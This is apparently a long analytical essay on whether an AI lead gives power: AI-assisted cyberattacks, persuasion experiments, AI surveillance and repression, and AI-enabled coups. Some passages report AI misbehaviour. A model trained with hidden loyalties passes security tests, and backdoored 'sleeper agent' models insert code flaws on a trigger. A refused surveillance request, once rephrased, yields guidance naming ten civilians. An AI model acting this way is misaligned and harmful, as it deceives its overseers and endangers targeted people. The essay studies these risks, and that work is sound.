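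Some systems have no connection to the internet, and Weisiger says that even artificial general intelligence would have no reliable way across such an "air gap". The Stuxnet worm did reach an isolated Iranian plant, probably on a portable drive that somebody carried in, so an attacker may need a spy or a careless employee as well as a good model. Isolation protects missile controls better than it protects banks, which can't serve customers offline.

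The leader can also be hacked. Lohn notes that because hacking is cheap, a less advanced country can threaten the many digital systems of a more advanced one. A country that had used its AI lead to automate its economy would probably lose more from a break-in than a poorer rival that still did much of its work by hand.

### Why secret access makes a poor threat

A state can show an enemy its missiles without making them less dangerous. But if it shows that it can switch off the enemy's power grid by hacking, the enemy learns where to look for the vulnerability and can fix it. If the state gives no details, the enemy may think it is bluffing.

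Threatening a cyberattack can prompt the target to close the security gap the attack relies on, which lowers *p*, the target's estimate of the chance that it will be punished for refusing. For example, if a blackout would do harm of 100 and the target has a 90% chance of closing the gap once it hears the threat, the expected harm from refusing is 10. The target should then reject any demand that would harm it more than that. The attacker may also not want to make the threat, because it could no longer spy through the gap once the target closed it.

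A large AI lead could partly solve this problem. If the leader knows of several ways into a system, it can reveal one and threaten to use the rest. Suppose it knows of five, and after it reveals one, the target has an independent 50% chance of finding each of the other four. The chance that the target misses at least one is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A leader whose models kept finding new flaws would not need a stock of them, because the target would know it could find more. The target could still disconnect the system or prepare to work without it, and a government that expected to lose its electricity might also retaliate by other means.

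Attackers can also do the damage first and then demand something for repairing it, as criminals do when they encrypt an organisation's files and sell the key. In 2021 the owner of the largest American fuel pipeline paid about $4.4 million after such an attack. But when the criminal group Conti crippled parts of Costa Rica's government in 2022 and demanded $10 million, and later $20 million, the government declared a national emergency and refused to pay. That ransom was much smaller than what an AI leader might demand from a rival.

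### Ukraine and the attacks of 2026

Russia had strong reasons to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine. Shortly before its troops crossed the border in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe, including many in Ukraine. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers, and the company needed about a week to restore most services. Ukraine kept fighting after both attacks. Weisiger points out that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society in the way people once feared, and Lohn thinks Russia's preference for conventional weapons gives some support to the view that hacking is less useful to attackers than people had believed.

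The war in Ukraine is an imperfect comparison, because Russia had no large lead in AI and American technology companies helped Ukraine defend its networks. An attacker with far better models than its enemy might do much more damage. But the war shows that a population can endure serious disruption when it is fighting for its independence.

More recent attacks have used AI. In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down after an attack that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said was AI-enabled. Pension and welfare payments continued (Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026)). The European Commission and the Canadian government reported similar attacks, and Canada did not name the attackers (WPXI's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026)).

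The NCSC says that the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In response, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of the government's defences, and called for international safeguards. If the attackers wanted Britain to change a policy, there is no public sign that they succeeded.

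### How persuasive AI is

Changing people's minds would make threats unnecessary. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled and highly motivated human persuaders, the best of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000. The experiments involved 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

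| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of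 accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

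Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for particular candidates during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points. But these studies measured what people said, not how they voted. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments with ordinary campaign methods, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

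One difficulty is getting people to listen. The conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. If 2% of an electorate had such a conversation and their opinions moved by 12.9 points, the average across the electorate would move by only 0.26 points, falling to 0.04 points after most of the effect had faded. A popular chatbot would already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people use one every week. If half of an electorate used a biased chatbot and their opinions moved by even 1.9 points, the average would move by about 1 point, which could matter in a close election.

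The country with the best models won't necessarily be the most persuasive. A study in *Science* tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 British participants (AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*). The researchers could train very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones (University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). A government or party could therefore use such a model to answer a foreign campaign, although the experiments didn't test this because nobody in them argued the other side.

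### From opinions to governments

Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and most people have no strong reason to oppose a children's charity. A government that gave up its weapons or closed its AI laboratories would risk its survival. Its officials would have months to decide, experts to consult and rivals eager to point out a mistake.

A foreign power could instead try to help a friendlier party win an election. In Moldova in 2025, a BBC reporter joined a Russian-funded network that paid people to post propaganda before the parliamentary election and taught them to write it with ChatGPT. The pro-European governing party kept its majority. Even a successful campaign might bring only limited influence, because the new government would still have its own interests and would need to win re-election. In a dictatorship, public opinion would matter less unless it led to a revolt.

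Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-generated has not reduced its persuasive effect, which is some evidence against Weisiger's prediction that suspected AI propaganda would harden resistance. But being told that a machine wrote a message is different from suspecting, during a war, that an enemy's machine wrote it. Weisiger's prediction therefore remains plausible for an occupied country, though it applies less to peacetime, when people may not suspect a foreign power.

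### Persuading a few officials

Influence over a few officials may be a bigger worry than mass campaigns, because a few people make most important government decisions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated to the United Nations. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. He didn't cause the war alone, since the Bush administration already wanted to remove Saddam. In Dahl's terms, his influence was only the amount by which his story raised the chance of an invasion. But his case shows that false information can help push even a powerful state into a very harmful decision when it reaches the right officials and supports what they already believe.

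An AI system could try the same thing with many officials at once, with messages tailored to what it knew about each one. But it would first have to reach them, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect governments and companies to check more carefully who can contact whom as AI improves.

AI can influence officials through the advice they ask it for. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone can use the same persuasive models, the companies that build them gain power by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. A government with authority over such a company might be able to shape the advice foreign ministries receive without making a threat or revealing that it wants anything.

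A small bias in an AI adviser would be hard to notice. Suppose the adviser would normally recommend the option that suits the leading country in half of all close decisions, and its maker raises this to 60%. A government that looked only at the advice it had received would need about 200 such decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance, and it may face only a few important ones a year. The government could also test the adviser on thousands of invented cases, or compare it with models from other countries. But a model that favoured its maker only when it detected a real negotiation might pass these tests.

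Biased advice would most affect technical questions and close decisions, such as which supplier to use or how to word a regulation. A government would check the reasoning behind advice to give up its nuclear weapons. But many small decisions can add up, especially if they make a country more dependent on the AI leader's technology. The danger would grow if a government relied on AI so heavily that it let its own experts go, because fewer people could then recognise bad advice.

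## Surveillance and control over a population

A government has far more power over people at home than over officials abroad. It controls the police and courts, and often the networks, schools and jobs that people depend on. To use AI against its opponents, it has to collect data, identify the people in it, predict who might cause trouble, and act on those predictions. The first three steps take much less labor with AI, but the last still depends largely on people.

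### From data to arrest

Collecting information about a whole population used to take a huge staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. Phones, bank cards and cameras now produce much of the same information automatically, and governments can buy some of it. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how US federal agencies can legally buy bulk data that links an anonymous social media account to its owner's real name, because the owner once used the account to log in to a delivery service.

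Facial recognition can turn a picture of a crowd into a list of names. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 contract in which a Chinese police department ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

Prediction is harder. In Xinjiang, a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for behaviour that officials regard as a sign of instability. Officials sometimes act on uncertain results, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026). According to leaked documents published in 2019, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to camps. The Chinese company Geedge Networks has tried to use telecommunications, social media and location data to predict who might become a dissident.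 Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* reports that this work seems to be at the research stage and that American chip controls appear to have slowed it.

After surveillance software identifies people, someone still has to act. Under China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that began in 1998, the system alerts local police when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, but officers have to go and stop the journey (Xu 2020, *To Repress or to Co-opt*).

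Governments can carry out some punishments with little more than a database. In 2004 Venezuela's government distributed a list of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez. Xu cites research that found a 5% fall in the earnings of people on the list. In 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, mostly to stop them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. A red code barred its holder from trains and public buildings.

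Arrests and imprisonment need police, courts and guards. China also relies on residents' committees and other local organisations. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes the government as merging these organisations with digital technology. Neighbours can notice a visitor who can't be tracked by phone because he left it at home, and they can visit residents in person.

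Control over a population also depends heavily on whether security forces act against the opposition that surveillance identifies. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not attack them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### Reading everyone's messages

Older censorship software searched for banned words, and people learned to avoid them. Chinese internet users wrote "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, until censors blocked that too. A language model can often recognise such a reference from context. It can also translate dialects and summarise what one person has written on several platforms.

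Language models can greatly reduce the labour needed for surveillance. A government that wanted to read 100 million short messages a day would need 50,000 analysts if each could read 2,000 a day. A small language model could read them all for about $1,000 a day, assuming about 100 tokens (pieces of words) per message and a price of $0.10 per million tokens.

Governments have used language models in this way in several recent cases. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably in China, whose users were working on a tool to search Western social media for calls to protest. The users edited and debugged the tool's code with ChatGPT, but the tool itself seemed to run on other models.

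Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. One Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religion had replaced many teams of analysts and used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Other Chinese officials had Claude judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and choose possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system that took data from mobile phone companies and compiled files on individuals.

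These governments did not need a lead in AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that none of the surveillance cases involved its most powerful models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Mali's government then ran its system locally with other models. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026) describes a case in which safeguards helped only a little. Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten civilians.

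This evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, observing its own customers, and Anthropic was not always confident about who they were. The evidence is stronger for the claim that AI saves labour than for the claim that AI makes repression more effective. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target.

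Language models also suit the way China censors. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Telling the two apart takes judgement, and a model can do it cheaply. A government without that ability may have to block whole websites or shut down the internet, which also hurts businesses. Feldstein, in *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, calls this kind of conflict the dictator's digital dilemma, and precise censorship makes it easier to escape.

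### What surveillance has changed in China

Xu argues that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example by spending on welfare. Once he can identify the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties before and after they completed parts of the Golden Shield. The first phase was mainly population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005. Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts then rose 11.6% more in those prefectures than elsewhere, or 3.6% by a more cautious method. Welfare spending grew more slowly.

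The second phase put networks of street cameras into 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Recorded detentions of political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. This increase nearly doubled the rate but amounts to only about 66 extra detentions a year across the 660 counties. The true number is probably higher, because the records come from human rights groups, which can't learn of every case. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data.

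Most of this technology was older than modern AI. Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition, using contracts that Chinese government bodies signed between 2013 and 2019 and 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. Police agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest in their area.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less of it would have been misleading, because police buy more where they expect trouble. Some weather makes protests more likely, and local police can't choose it. In places with one standard deviation more police AI (a common measure of how far places differ from the average), weather that favoured protest produced about a quarter less additional unrest. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather's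 effect on unrest fell by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

The study is good evidence that facial recognition helps police prevent local protests. But the main estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in some versions of the analysis, and protests that depend on the weather may be easier to prevent than protests by determined people. Beraja and colleagues say that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability.

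They also found that police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Two years after getting its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, an AI company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Repression can therefore help fund progress in some kinds of AI.

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, ran two survey experiments on how more than 2,000 Chinese internet users react to surveillance. They told everyone about its benefits, and told some groups that the government also wanted to monitor the population or repress particular people. They conclude that people weigh risks against benefits and reject some kinds of surveillance when the risks become more obvious. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, they argue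 that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and revise their view of the risks.

### False alarms

Very few people ever organise a protest, so even an accurate system for predicting who will do so accuses mostly innocent people. Let *b* be the share of the population that is planning one, *s* the share of these organisers that the system flags, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who really are organisers is

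*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Take a city of 10 million people with 1,000 organisers, and a system that finds 90% of them.

| Innocent people flagged by mistake | Organisers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

With a 1% error rate, the police would have more than 100,000 people to investigate. If each investigation took ten hours, that would keep over 500 officers busy for a year.

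AI could also do much of the checking. A second test with the same accuracy, and with errors unrelated to those of the first, would leave 810 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people, so 45% of those still on the list would be organisers. But if both tests use the same phone records, both will probably flag an innocent person who often visits a dissident relative.

Political prediction is also harder than recognising faces. Developers have millions of labelled photographs to train a facial recognition system but few examples of people who went on to start an uprising, and the next uprising may start differently.

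### How AI can mislead a ruler

A dictator lacks the elections and free press from which a democratic leader learns what people think. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that machine learning, which seems to measure public opinion without the risks of open debate, learns from data that fear and censorship have already distorted. It may then confirm what the ruler wants to believe, and the people at the top may not notice the bias.

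Suppose 60% of a population is unhappy with the government and 60% of those people hide it. A system that reads everyone's messages perfectly will find that 24% of the population is unhappy. If a crackdown then frightens more of the unhappy people into hiding it, so that 90% do, the figure falls to 6%. The ruler may conclude that the crackdown made him popular, although nobody has changed their mind.

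Officials distort data too. Chinese county leaders have reason to conceal unrest because their careers depend partly on keeping their areas calm. When officials in Zhengzhou turned healthy people's codes red, they corrupted a system meant to track a disease. The central government can use AI to compare local reports with other evidence, such as satellite images or social media, and catch some of the lies. But it still needs officials willing to tell the ruler that his policy has failed. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions.

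Farrell and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT appeared. A good language model might detect sarcasm or fear that older software missed, and a ruler could use it to generate arguments against his plans. But it still couldn't detect opinions that people had stopped expressing anywhere.

### Why intimidation works even when prediction is poor

A government can deter protest by making it dangerous, even without knowing who will protest. As with threats between states, the deterrent effect depends on how much safer people are if they comply than if they don't.

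Facial recognition makes protesting riskier because the police can identify protesters afterwards, even if they did not anticipate the protest. Suppose a protester has a 50% chance of being punished and someone who stays at home has a 1% chance. Protesting then adds 49 percentage points to the risk, even if nearly everyone the police punish stayed at home. Mistaken punishments weaken the deterrent only if they become very common. If people who stayed at home had a 40% chance of being punished, protesting would add only 10 points.

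Later work by Xu, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), supports the argument about intimidation. Using an experiment, a national survey and evidence from the aftermath of a 2015 explosion in Tianjin, he found that digital surveillance and human informers both deter political participation. He thinks digital surveillance can spread quickly because it is less obviously intrusive and so meets less resistance.

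Fear of punishment deters people less when a crowd is large. If the police can punish 500 people, each person's risk is 50% in a crowd of 1,000 but 0.5% in a crowd of 100,000. People may therefore join only if they expect a huge crowd. AI helps the government punish more people and remove messages about a crowd forming.

In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Xinjiang, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper. China's surveillance system did not prevent the protests, but police used phone data and cameras to trace some of those who took part. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The spread of the virus and the economic cost of the restrictions were also reasons to drop them, but the protests may have influenced the decision despite the surveillance.

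### Exiles

Some governments use AI against critics who have left the country. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) say in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that this undermines the safety exile once offered. Townhall's *Chinese Official Thought ChatGPT Was Private* (2026), relaying a CNN report, describes a Chinese official who used ChatGPT to keep a log of a campaign against critics abroad. Participants posed as American immigration officers and forged court documents to try to get a dissident's social media account removed. The campaign still needed hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts.

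A government needs the other country's help or a secret operation to arrest a critic abroad. It often threatens relatives who stayed behind instead, so much of its power over exiles comes from its control at home. Monitoring can make exiles censor themselves. But in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) analyse Anthropic's cases and note that Anthropic did not show that the spying had led to physical attacks.

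### Selling surveillance to other governments

Chinese companies sell surveillance systems around the world. Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries that used Chinese AI surveillance technology in 2019, and *Business Standard* reports that Geedge has sold its network software to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan. The seller may gain access to the buyer's information. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, but China denied the report. A buyer may also need the seller for repairs and updates.

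Neither kind of dependence has visibly made buyers obedient. Ecuador began installing a Chinese-built network of cameras and emergency centres in 2011 and also borrowed heavily from China. But it moved closer to the United States under its next president, and in 2021 it signed an American financing agreement that required it to keep Chinese companies out of its telecommunications networks. Pakistan is much friendlier to China, but it was a close ally long before it bought from Geedge, so by Dahl's measure the sale may have added very little influence.

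Buyers can also change suppliers. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that Pakistan had replaced Canadian internet filtering equipment with Geedge's. Israeli, European and American companies sell surveillance tools too, and Mali's government managed with one consultant and models it could run itself. A ruler who thought only one foreign supplier could keep him in power would be easier to pressure, but he would have a strong reason to find another. Selling surveillance tools gives the buyer more control over its own population but brings the seller mainly money and perhaps some intelligence.

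### Gaza before 7 October 2023

Israel monitored Gaza intensively from outside. It flew drones overhead, intercepted communications and controlled much of the infrastructure that Gaza's phone networks depended on. In 2021 it completed a barrier costing about $1.1 billion, with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, disabled cameras and guns with small drones and broke through the barrier in dozens of places. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

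Israel had collected important warnings. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the October 2023 attack, but that officers thought Hamas couldn't carry it out. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and a senior officer dismissed her warning. Soldiers who watched the border cameras also reported unusual training. The Israeli military's inquiry later concluded that the military had wrongly believed Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

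AI might have connected these warnings, and today's models are much better at this than those of 2023. But commanders who rejected a correct warning from an analyst might have rejected the same warning from a machine. Hamas had also adapted by sharing its plans with only a small group and avoiding phones.

Israel also lacked the means to act on much of what it saw. It had withdrawn its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, so it had no police there to question suspects or search houses. A government that has police in a territory can arrest a dozen organisers before they build an army. Israel could bomb Gaza or restrict trade and travel, but it couldn't stop Hamas from recruiting and training thousands of fighters.

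### Why control is easier at home

Surveillance is more effective against a disarmed population than against an armed state because the population still has to organize. Citizens who want to resist need to find one another, agree on a plan and trust that others will turn up, and surveillance can stop them at each stage. A foreign government already has leaders, secure communications and an army, so knowing that it intends to refuse a demand doesn't stop it from refusing.

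A government can also punish people much more easily at home than abroad. It can dismiss a teacher or imprison an organiser without risking a war, and can keep doing so for years. To do the same in another country, it would have to invade and would then need local police and informers. AI-controlled machines could replace some of them, but the occupied population might still have weapons and foreign support.

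Surveillance could make authoritarian rule last longer even if AI gave no country control over its rivals. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings only 32. A dictator who faced a 5% risk of such removal each year, divided among causes in the same proportions, would last 20 years on average. If surveillance prevented every uprising and changed nothing else, the average would rise to about 22 years. If it also prevented half of all coups, the average would rise to about 36 years.

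So watching officials and officers may do more to keep a dictator in power than watching the public. Xu adds that a ruler who stops protests early depends less on the army to put them down, which reduces the risk of a coup. But the people who run the surveillance system could use it against him, and he could still ruin the economy or lose a war because nobody dared to correct him.

Authoritarian governments can get most of these benefits without leading in AI. Facial recognition is widely available, and the models used for the reading in Anthropic's cases were not the company's best. A democracy that stayed ahead could deny these governments some chips and the newest models, but it probably couldn't take away the systems they already use on their own people.

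## Who controls the lead inside the leading country

A ruler who can watch everyone in his country still depends on people to do the watching, collect taxes, run the railways and shoot at protesters, and he loses power if enough of them refuse. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. Gene Sharp developed this idea into a theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973).

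In March 1920, soldiers who opposed Germany's new republic occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The regular army's commanders would not fire on them, so the elected government fled. But Kapp gave up four days later, after civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike.

One person's refusal to carry out an order stops a ruler only if the ruler can't find someone else to do it, so this check often fails. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government replaced him, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

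Suppose a plot needs 20 particular commanders, any of whom could stop it, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If machines running copies of one AI model replaced the commanders, they would probably all obey or all refuse. If the chance of refusal were still 10%, the plot would go ahead 90% of the time.

### How AI could replace accomplices

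*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and describes three ways this could become possible.

A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Each replacement would remove someone who might have refused an illegal order. He could make many of these replacements openly by arguing that machines are cheaper or that a foreign rival is automating its own army.

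The head of an AI company could instead give its systems a hidden loyalty. They would serve their users normally but act for him when it mattered. Governments would then buy and install the systems without knowing about the loyalty.

A few people could also keep the strongest systems to themselves. With millions of copies working on strategy, hacking and weapons design, they might outmanoeuvre everyone who had only weaker models. This route to control depends most directly on an AI lead. A company might be years ahead of the systems that its country's courts, legislature and police use, even if it is only months ahead of its closest competitor.

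One scenario with hidden loyalties starts in a company where AI already does most of the research. The chief executive has it train the next generation of models to serve him secretly, and few people work closely enough on the training to notice. Those models help train their successors and pass the loyalty on. The armed forces later put the company's models into autonomous robots, which pass every security test because they behave normally until the coup begins. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions were enough for some past coups when other forces stayed out, so the chief executive would not need to control the whole army.

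Some experiments support the part of this scenario about passing tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for an aim that researchers had hidden in a model. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could question the model but not see its internal workings or training data, did not. So inspectors with full access can sometimes find a hidden aim, but these were simple cases, and nobody has shown that a loyalty could survive several generations of training.

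### What a coup still requires

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson begins with how people stage coups without AI. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He concluded that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war, so plotters try to make their victory look certain, often by taking over a broadcaster. Attempts led by top commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those from the lowest ranks less than a third.

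Let *R* be what an officer gains by backing a successful coup, and *C* what he loses by backing a failed one. If staying neutral costs him nothing, he should join when the probability of success is above

*C* / (*R* + *C*)

If an officer would lose three times as much from a failed plot as he would gain from a successful one, he needs to think success is at least 75% likely before he joins. Plotters don't have to persuade machines that obey them. These machines would also make success look more likely to human officers, so a plotter might win over a largely human army by controlling only the machines in the capital.

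Physical force is a harder requirement to meet. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and few armed robots that can work without them. Building and fielding a robot army would take years unless AI also sped up manufacturing. A plotter with excellent software but no robots could disrupt communications between loyal units, but would still need people with guns to occupy buildings and arrest opponents.

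A new ruler also needs many people to accept his authority. In February 1981, armed men held Spain's parliament hostage. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the army to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed within a day. AI could help a plotter forge such a broadcast or flood the country with false reports, though a confused officer might well wait instead of joining the coup.

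An elected leader trying to seize power starts with more legitimacy than a colonel. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law. Yoon withdrew it about six hours after declaring it. Robots that obeyed only the president might have kept the lawmakers out.

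Public acceptance would matter less if machines did most of the work. A general strike could bring down Kapp because Germany couldn't function without its workers. If AI systems ran the power stations, ministries and farms, a strike would put much less pressure on a ruler.

AI would probably help plotters most with secrecy, by reducing the number of people who have to know about the plot. If each of 50 people had a 5% chance of informing the authorities, the plot would have only an 8% chance of staying secret. But training a model leaves records of data, code and computing time, and at present hundreds of employees at a large AI company could notice something odd in them.

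A coup by robots looks impossible with today's armies. But an elected leader could use AI to replace disobedient officials and monitor his officers without any new weapons, and this could make a later seizure of power much easier.

### Whether a company can defy its own government

A company with the best AI has something its government wants, but it depends on that government for permits, contracts and the protection of the courts. The East India Company is an extreme precedent. In the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India, but it held its powers under a charter from Parliament. Parliament took those powers away in 1858 after a huge rebellion in India, and the company's directors, who lived in London, could not use their army to resist.

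The American government showed similar authority in June 2026, when an export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within hours. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over who decides how the armed forces may use AI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied the US government since 2024 and was the first advanced AI company whose tools agencies used for classified work, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* values Anthropic's Pentagon contract at up to $200 million.

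Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not yet safe for either use, as the judge recorded in the March court order *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The Pentagon argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses technology it has bought, as long as the use is lawful.

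Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following sequence of events, taken from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

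President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The administration also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formalised the designation under two laws.

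The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the armed forces kept using Claude. Hegseth had given them six months to phase it out, but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using it in operations against Iran in late September. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems "are not just plug and play".

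Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, however, said that replacing Claude at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir supplies Maven to the Pentagon, so it has an interest in reassuring its customer.

### Why two courts disagreed

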